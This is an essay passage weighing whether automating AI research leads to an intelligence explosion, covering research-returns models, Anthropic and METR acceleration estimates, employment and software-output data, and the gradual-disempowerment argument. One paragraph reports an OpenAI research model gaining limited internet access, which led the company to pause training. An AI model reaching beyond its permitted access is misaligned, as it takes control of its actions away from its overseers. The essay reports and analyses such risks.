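2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2

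So the machine's intelligence doubles once, in total, and then stops.

That ceiling comes from assuming that each machine starts its design from scratch. If machines instead build on their predecessors' work, a square law corresponds to r = ½, and intelligence rises by the same amount every year without limit. Naam's conclusion that there would be no takeoff still holds. But he borrowed the square law from approximate methods in chemistry, as an analogy, so we can't use it to determine r for AI.

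His other example is a real feedback loop. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processors to design better processors, which then run better design software. This has gone on for decades and helped sustain Moore's law, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant and progress did not explode.

The chip industry is a good test case because economists have measured its research effort. Thorstad rightly treats the 18-fold rise in the effort behind Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 as a prime example of ideas getting harder to find. But that is only about four doublings of effort, and transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those years. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistor counts, so r was around 5 on that measure. Diminishing returns are compatible with a runaway, and the r = 1.2 column above includes them. To rule out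 a runaway, Thorstad would have to show that the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than researchers' ability to find them.

Intel had no such explosion mainly because its processors never replaced its engineers. The processors did the calculations, while people supplied the ideas, and the number of people grew only as fast as Intel hired them. A chip with twice as many transistors also doesn't do twice as much chip research, which is Thorstad's point about intelligence. Intel is therefore good evidence that tools that only help researchers don't cause an explosion, but poor evidence about tools that replace them.

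### Estimates of r

The most detailed reply to the sceptics is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It defines r as the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research ever done on it doubles, and tries to measure this from the past. If algorithms improve by 28% a year while the number of programmers grows by 7%, for example, r is about 28/7, or 4. Forethought made that estimate itself and took the others from Epoch AI:

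| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---:|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought gave the most weight to image recognition, where the likely range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. These figures count only savings in computing or data. Developers also improve models after their main training and give them entirely new abilities, and Forethought thought each of these might double r. Its best guess was 1 to 4, which it then reduced to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and researchers in this scenario would not.

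Recent figures for language models give about the same range for r. Staff at AI laboratories grew 140% a year, or 1.26 doublings. If software improved threefold a year, or 1.58 doublings, then r was about 1.25. At the 2.1-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues measured, r was 0.85, and at Anson Ho's guess of tenfold it was 2.6. These estimates are crude, since not every employee is a researcher and the periods don't match exactly. Still, they suggest that estimates of past software progress differ too much to settle whether r was above or below 1.

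Forethought concluded that a runaway was "at least decently likely" if AI took over all the research and nobody intervened, but that nobody could be confident either way. Even the fizzle that sceptics expect could bring rapid progress. Forethought fixes λ at 1, whereas the earlier examples fixed β. On that assumption, if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last: 30 days, then 41, 55, 74 and 100. The software would still improve about 30-fold within a year, starting from systems that could already do all of an AI company's research. Forethought very roughly likens this to the current yearly improvement of the best AI from software, chips and spending combined.

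### Whether a shortage of chips would stall research

AI researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work, and that takes chips. In 2025, Forethought expected that within a few years the hardware used to train a leading model would be able to run millions of copies of it. But those copies may have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas.

A small addition to the growth model shows how much this matters. Let research effort depend on both labour, L, and computing, C:

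R = L^a × C^(1−a)

With C fixed, doubling the labour multiplies R by only 2^a, and r shrinks by the factor a. If r would be 2 without the shortage, it falls to 1.2 when a is 0.6, which still produces a runaway, and to 0.8 when a is 0.4, which produces a fizzle.

Forethought lists several ways around the shortage of computing power. Better software can let the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also experiment on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Millions of tireless AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also concentrate on prompts and other improvements that need little training.

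The reply about small experiments is now weaker because Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the savings they measured appear only at large scale. Researchers with fixed hardware might never run experiments large enough to show the advantage of the next architecture as important as the transformer.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff and computing at leading AI companies to estimate how easily one can replace the other. When they measured computing as the total available for research, labour was a good substitute for it, which implies that a shortage of chips would not stop runaway AI progress. When they measured it as the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, labour and computing hardly substituted for each other at all. Which result applies depends on whether researchers need full-scale experiments, and nobody has established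 whether they do.

Training a large model can also take several months, and a company cannot use the model until it is trained. In the r = 1.2 example with a first doubling of six months, the doubling time falls to three months after five doublings, and the length of a training run then starts to matter. Forethought answers that companies can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company can make its runs a third as long and still do the equivalent of ten times as much training. Forethought thinks the need to train would probably delay a runaway but not prevent it.

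### Developers with and without AI

The growth models predict what would happen if AI did all the research. How much AI speeds up research now has to be measured, and the people who use it turn out to be bad judges of this. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

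These programmers knew their own projects very well, so there was less for AI to add, and they used AI tools from early 2025. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported newer data in which programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each group included no effect. By then METR had trouble running the trial because many programmers did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks for that reason. AI presumably helped most on those tasks, so the real saving was probably larger.

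The first result is out of date as a measure of AI, but it is still a useful warning about self-reports. METR (2026) raised the same concern in May, when it reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a report on the risks of its models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence because of its small sample, the wording of its questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers.

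### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that measuring how much AI speeds up AI development takes direct evidence from inside a company, because public tests can't reveal it. Anthropic has published more of this evidence than most companies. Its best-known figure is the share of its code that Claude writes. That share was 80% in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and over 90% by September, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

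Nobody thinks Anthropic's research went 45 times faster. AI makes code so easy to produce that people ask for a lot they would never have bothered to write. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a post that an engineer's productivity might less than double when AI writes 90% of the code. Tokenfeed reports that Anthropic considered an earlier eightfold rise in code an overstatement of the true gain. In a survey of 130 employees, the estimated gain was fourfold, and Anthropic thought the real number was somewhat lower.

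Writing code is also only part of the job. If it takes up 30% of a researcher's time and AI reduces that to zero, the research goes about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7). The other 70% includes choosing experiments, waiting for them and working out what they mean. Anthropic has compared Claude's choice of the next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

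*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September, gives a figure closer to the input the growth models require. It estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it depends on how those models interpret "led". People still supervised the work, and the estimate doesn't measure how much time was saved. If the 26% had taken no time and the rest had gone at the old speed, research would have been about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since people have to check what Claude does.

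The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is more striking than the level, but hard to extrapolate, because a share that kept growing 26-fold every six months would have passed 100% in November. The writer Benjamin Todd drew a gentler curve through Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

### From faster staff to faster progress

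Even a perfect measurement of how much faster the staff work would leave the problem of chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if employees worked about five times as fast. A model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the requirement at about eight times. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which would be about 40 times if staff were already four times as productive. If progress rises as some fixed power of labour, these figures also imply how much a fourfold gain is worth:

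| Source | Labour speed-up that doubles progress | Progress with labour 4× as fast |
|---|---:|---:|
| Redwood Research | 5× | 1.8× |
| AI Futures Project | 8× | 1.6× |
| Anthropic | about 40× | 1.3× |

This is a more practical form of the earlier dispute over substituting labour for chips. Anthropic's figure implies that adding labour barely helps. Redwood thought the figure was far too pessimistic, but also doubted that the staff were four times as productive.

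### METR's measurement of the pace

A more direct method is to measure how quickly the models themselves improve. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They saw internal data on computing, staff numbers and test scores, including those of unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, the company had therefore made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the earlier rate.

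METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. If so, software progress must have sped up by a larger factor than total progress. Suppose hardware used to supply 60% of progress and software 40%, as over the decade to 2023. The total has risen from 1 to 1.9, so if hardware still supplies 0.6, software now supplies 1.3, more than three times its earlier 0.4.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make Anthropic roughly 1.7 times as fast. That speedup requires staff to work about 3.4 times as fast by Redwood's conversion, close to what they reported in the survey, but about 17 times as fast by Anthropic's. Either AI had become much more helpful since the spring, or Anthropic had underestimated what extra labour could do.

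The 1.9 figure is rough. Different choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this lower number may arise because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggest, or because its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' are. The tests consist of well-specified tasks, and many have become too easy. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), points out that the public models alone would also fit a single jump in the spring, when Anthropic announced Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after.

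Anthropic redacted some evidence from METR's report to avoid helping competitors. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which anyone would need to estimate r, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement to an unusual degree. METR took no payment, but it depends on companies for access. One member of its team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

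The result still surprised informed people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and ryan_greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had written in August that AI made its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

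The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets it when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has also passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The published data can't settle whether it has, because the central estimate is 1.9 and the range starts near 1.

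### Whether the acceleration will compound

METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". For now, Anthropic is like a much faster version of Intel, because people still supply something the machines lack. The comparison may not last, since METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

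If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A simple version of this calculation uses Sotala's series. Anthropic made two years of ordinary progress in the past year. If the next two years' worth takes six months, the two years' worth after that takes three months, and so on, all the later periods add up to one year. If the pace instead stays at double the old rate, the next two years' worth takes another twelve months.

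Over the next six months, progress would run at four times the old rate in the compounding version and twice the old rate in the steady version. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrow enough to distinguish these rates, so repeating the measurement in the spring of 2027 could show which version is closer, if someone has written tests hard enough for the new models by then.

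## Work, the economy and institutions: whether gradual change has been ordinary

AI research at Anthropic may be moving twice as fast as before, but few people outside the AI companies would say that their own lives have sped up. This gap is the best remaining evidence for the gradualness objection. AI test scores have risen quickly, and forecasters failed to predict much of the rise, but the effects on work and institutions could still be ordinary. Judging that requires evidence from offices, payrolls and universities.

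### Why effects can lag behind abilities

In January 2018, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten argued from the history of computing in a series of posts for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. Computing power had grown by about 60% a year for decades, or roughly ten-billion-fold in total. Felten called this a big deal but wrote that it had "not fundamentally changed the nature of human existence". He argued that people value computing for what it does for things like health. Each doubling of computing power improves health only a little, for example by helping researchers find drugs or evaluate treatments, so health improves more like savings at 1% interest than like computer chips.

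The weak part of this argument is its use of happiness to measure change. Felten pointed out that people are not ten billion times happier, but happiness barely changes in response to any technology. Americans have given pollsters much the same answers about their happiness since the 1970s, even though the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone all changed how people work, shop and find a spouse during that time.

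Two other Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, turned the idea of a lag into a general theory in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that a new method has no effect on the economy until somebody builds products from it and organisations change how they work. Slides that Narayanan prepared for a World Bank conference divide the process into stages:

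| Stage | Example | Where to look for progress |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Language models | Benchmarks |
| Products | AI code editors | Studies of how much a tool helps its users |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

Each stage has its own speed limit. Prospect gives two of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. Hospitals have tried AI that predicts conditions such as sepsis, but it has often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took much longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly the models improve.

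The word "normal" in the title of *AI as Normal Technology* is misleading, since the essay also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable. So the best-known argument that AI's effects will be slow doesn't support the claim that they will be ordinary. One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its readership, but it isn't evidence that hospitals, for example, will adopt AI any faster.

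Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, while announcing a new research organisation. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the models' capabilities will. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. In their medical example, the first group expects AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and the second replies only that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to also ask whether trials could be made faster.

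This version is hard to refute with news about AI's abilities, because it already assumes that they will grow. A better test is whether an industry with many regulations, safety risks and old habits changes within a few years, which none has done yet.

### How much people use AI at work

A quarter of American business establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The survey asks about AI use in any business function and counts establishments equally regardless of size, so a small firm that drafts its emails with a chatbot counts as much as a large one that has reorganized around AI. The share is over 60% among computing and publishing firms, while growth has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees. Even so, adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier.

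Surveys of workers give higher figures. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. Frequent users told Gallup that they now spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

In May 2026, 45.2% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 40.7% six months earlier, according to the GenAI Adoption Tracker, which is based on a nationally representative survey of adults aged 18 to 64. Workers used it for 6.3% of all working hours and saved 2.2% of them, according to *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). In a 40-hour week, 2.2% is 53 minutes per worker, or about two hours per user. American productivity normally grows by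 about 2% a year, so if people turned all the saved time into extra output, generative AI would have added roughly one ordinary year of productivity growth in the three and a half years since ChatGPT came out. This estimate may be too high, because people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial were.

Profits show little effect from AI either. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. This figure is also self-reported, and a company can benefit from AI without higher profits if its competitors use AI too and everyone cuts prices. Still, most companies don't report any effect on profit, so if AI is transforming business, the change has so far not been conspicuous.

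### Jobs lost and jobs waiting to be lost

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The economists also estimated that data-centre construction jobs had risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the general trend in construction. AI's most visible effect on American employment has therefore been more work for electricians and builders, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

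Neither number measures the full effect. A company that stops hiring, or lets a team shrink as people leave, announces no layoffs. Other companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The monthly counts also vary widely. Employers attributed a record 38,579 announced cuts to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. Using its own model, which is meant to include jobs that companies never advertised, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June.

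The losses seem to fall mostly on people starting their careers. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study from August 2026, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. This large effect on a small group can go unnoticed for a long time, because the firms are not sacking anyone and the young people who would have been hired don't know which jobs they missed.

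Steady progress in AI could still produce a sudden loss of jobs. Joseph Briggs of Goldman found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns, and estimated that AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg (2026), *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Spread over ten years, that is less than 1% of workers a year. If most of the displacement came in a single recession, job losses would exceed those of the 2008–09 recession, when America lost about 6% of its jobs. Goldman expects the present market, with little hiring and little firing, to last one more year (Lichtenberg (2026), *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Sceptics quoted in that article think bosses keep employees for reasons that have little to do with output, in which case the layoffs may never come.

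### From more code to more software

AI has had more time to affect software than any other industry, and its effects there show in detail how a large gain shrinks. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied records of when each developer started using particular AI tools.

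Comparing AI users with non-users would no longer work, because many apparent non-users use AI privately. So Demirer and colleagues compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. They also matched the pairs on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, and ran the same test on coding tools without AI to check that the method didn't produce an effect by itself. After developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, their output had grown as follows:

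| What the study counted | Output compared with before |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the people who still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. Their model chains several stages together, but a version with one AI stage and one human stage of equal weight shows what this number means:

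finished software = [(A^(−3) + H^(−3)) / 2]^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of code, H is the human work of reviewing and releasing it, and both start at 1. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3.

| Code (A) | Human work (H) | Finished software |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

If people review code no faster than before, a thousand times as much code is worth hardly more than 2.8 times as much. If AI speeds up the reviewing as well, none of the gain is lost, so the bottleneck lasts only as long as people do the reviewing. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can resolve such bottlenecks as long as the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

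The figure of 1.3 may be too low. One release can contain more than another, and the data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI companies have reported their biggest gains. Even a 30% increase in finished products would be extraordinary in most industries.

The figures for customers are worse. Demirer and colleagues tracked four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any of the four. Either the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and we can't tell which from the data. Demirer and colleagues also cite a similar finding for books by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while the average quality of new books fell.

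### Mathematics and the pause at OpenAI

If organisations and their habits set the pace of change, change should come fastest where they matter least. Pure mathematics is close to such a field, and working life there changed within months. A proof needs no factory, patients or customers, and a computer can check it.

Three graduate students at MIT set out to survey their mathematics department about AI for a letter they planned to write to it. The questionnaire spread to nearly 60 universities, and 268 graduate students and postdocs answered (DeepTech, *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研*, 2026). Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that about 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, while 9% said they had become more likely to. About 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated. Asked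 how they would feel if AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 people answered "very unhappy" and six answered "very happy".

The respondents were using AI anyway. More than half of those who used it for research disliked doing so, and about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT, mainly because they feared falling behind.

People upset about AI were probably more likely to answer the survey and to pass it on. Respondents who reported a lower chance of staying may still stay, and some may feel differently in a year. Romero's reading of the answers as the sign of a dying field goes beyond what a survey of career plans can show. But the mood has probably not improved since, because almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on October 6, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

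Even in mathematics, people are still a kind of bottleneck. A week after the announcement of that proof, mathematicians had not had time to understand its millions of lines of code. At about the same time, an Italian mathematician who had worked on the problem alone for nearly 12 years rushed out an unfinished manuscript. For anyone who does mathematics to understand it, much of the work is still to come, though few people in 2025 would have described the job that way.

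OpenAI's year was also unusual for a software company. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. In response, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that pausing was a normal response, even if the cause was not normal. Other industries also stop when something goes wrong, usually for longer. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes. No outside authority made that decision for OpenAI, which chose for itself when to stop and when to start again.

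### Revolutions that were slow to live through

Electricity is the standard example of a technology that spread slowly but had large effects, and Narayanan uses it in his slides. Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took roughly two more decades to reach half.

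The delay came mainly from how factories were laid out, rather than from the motors. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the belts and shafts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in new single-storey buildings. Many firms using AI today are probably still at the earlier stage, adding the new technology without reorganizing the work around it.

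AI is likely to spread faster than electricity did because people can use it on phones and computers they already own, whereas electricity needed power stations and wires to every building. Nearly half of American workers were using AI three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Workplaces still need time to reorganize around AI, as factories did with electricity.

The Industrial Revolution was slower still. Between about 1780 and 1830, British output per person grew by roughly half a per cent a year. At that rate, it takes some 140 years to double:

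ln 2 / 0.005 ≈ 139

Growth of half a per cent a year is far below the 19% of Christiano's "slow" takeoff. The Industrial Revolution would have looked ordinary in a single year's figures, yet British income per person is now more than ten times its 1800 level, and most people no longer work on the land.

Gradual change also hurt some workers. Britain had around 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820. Power looms spread over several decades, which gave the weavers time to adapt, but many still couldn't. By the 1860s only a few thousand remained, and their pay had fallen by more than half long before then. Average wages across the country barely rose until about 1840, although output per worker was growing.

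### How slow change could do lasting harm

British workers did eventually share in the gains, partly because factories needed them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if that need disappears. Their argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities or on an AI seizing power.

It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they can't ignore everyone's wishes for long. AI then takes over these roles one at a time, wherever it is cheaper or better. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, and a company or country that refuses falls behind its competitors. As institutions come to depend less on people, people lose their means of influencing them.

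The losses also reinforce each other. A company that earns most of its money from AI labour can spend some of it lobbying for friendlier laws. A government that collects its taxes from a few such companies has less reason to please voters, and voters who get their news and advice from AI systems may not object. People could end up unable to get their influence back, even though no single step looked like a catastrophe.

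Small yearly changes can add up to a large one. Suppose wages make up 60% of national income and their share falls by one percentage point a year. Few people would notice the change from one year to the next, but after 30 years the share would have halved, to 30%.

One reply is that people can have power without working, because they can own shares in AI companies and vote for higher taxes on them. Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a partial test, because their governments don't depend much on taxing their citizens. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So good institutions can survive citizens' loss of economic leverage, at least in a small, rich country where citizens still staff the government and the army. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world in which AI does those jobs too.

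Others reply that people will have AI advisers on their side, which could warn them and help them organise. This would help people notice what is happening, but it would do less about competition. A company can know that everyone would be better off keeping human staff and still be unable to afford to do so if its competitors don't.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in charge, with more and more of their work consisting of controlling AI. The GitHub data are consistent with this for now, because human review is the bottleneck for the software. But that also gives employers a reason to remove the review, since doing so raises the gain from 24% to 180% in the simplified formula above. Whether people keep control may therefore depend on whether they are willing to forgo that gain.

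The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is hard to test, because the early stages of the process it describes would look just like ordinary automation, most of which has been good for people. The paper doesn't establish that this process is likely, but it does show that slow change isn't necessarily safe, contrary to what many people who find gradual progress reassuring assume.

### A disagreement about history

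These comparisons all depend on which parts of the past one chooses. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the same is mostly true of the debate about whether AI will transform society. They divide people in the debate into "transformationalists", who expect human-level AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will do so. In their view, technical knowledge does little to settle the debate, because the two sides disagree about whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation speeds up or slows down in the long run.

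On the last question, they describe a race between innovations and bottlenecks. This extends the dispute about diminishing returns in AI research to technology as a whole. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. As with computer chips, this decline alone doesn't rule out acceleration.

People on both sides have made wrong predictions by fitting curves to history. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, preferred S-shaped curves, which level off. In 2005 he used one to predict that internet use would settle at around 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

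Fisher and Severini place the heavier burden of proof on the transformationalists, as Felten did. That burden is reasonable for those who call the transformation inevitable. But "the results will be ordinary" is also a long-run prediction, based on the same few centuries of history. Someone who is unsure which pattern will continue isn't justified in assuming the more comfortable one by default.

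They also underrate how much evidence can settle. People may never agree on whether AI is "really" intelligent, but the mathematicians' problem doesn't depend on the answer. Demirer and colleagues could use data to answer whether human review limits software output, and somebody can check again next year.

### Why superintelligence is a separate case

Every figure on jobs, profits and productivity comes from AI that falls short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, mostly from AI that assists people, who decide what to ask for and what to do with the answer. Felten's ten-billion-fold gain was also in machines that people directed. People had to find uses for all that computing, which was the slow part, whereas a superintelligence could look for uses itself.

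AI would probably remove some bottlenecks. An AI better than any engineer could review code, and one better than any manager could reorganise a factory. Other bottlenecks would last longer. If a drug takes four years to find and eight to test, an AI that finds drugs instantly cuts the total only from twelve years to eight, because patients still need time to recover or fall ill. The AI might shorten the testing with better simulations, if regulators came to trust them. No one knows how much of the economy is limited by each kind of bottleneck.

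Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. They also decline to look beyond the advanced AI in their own scenario, arguing that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted electricity or computers. This is honest, but it means that the strongest theory of slow effects does not cover superintelligence, which the argument was originally about.

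In the 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses. For decades, railways had increased demand for horses, which carried goods to and from the stations, and the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. After engines became small enough to put in a cart, the number fell to about 3 million by 1960.
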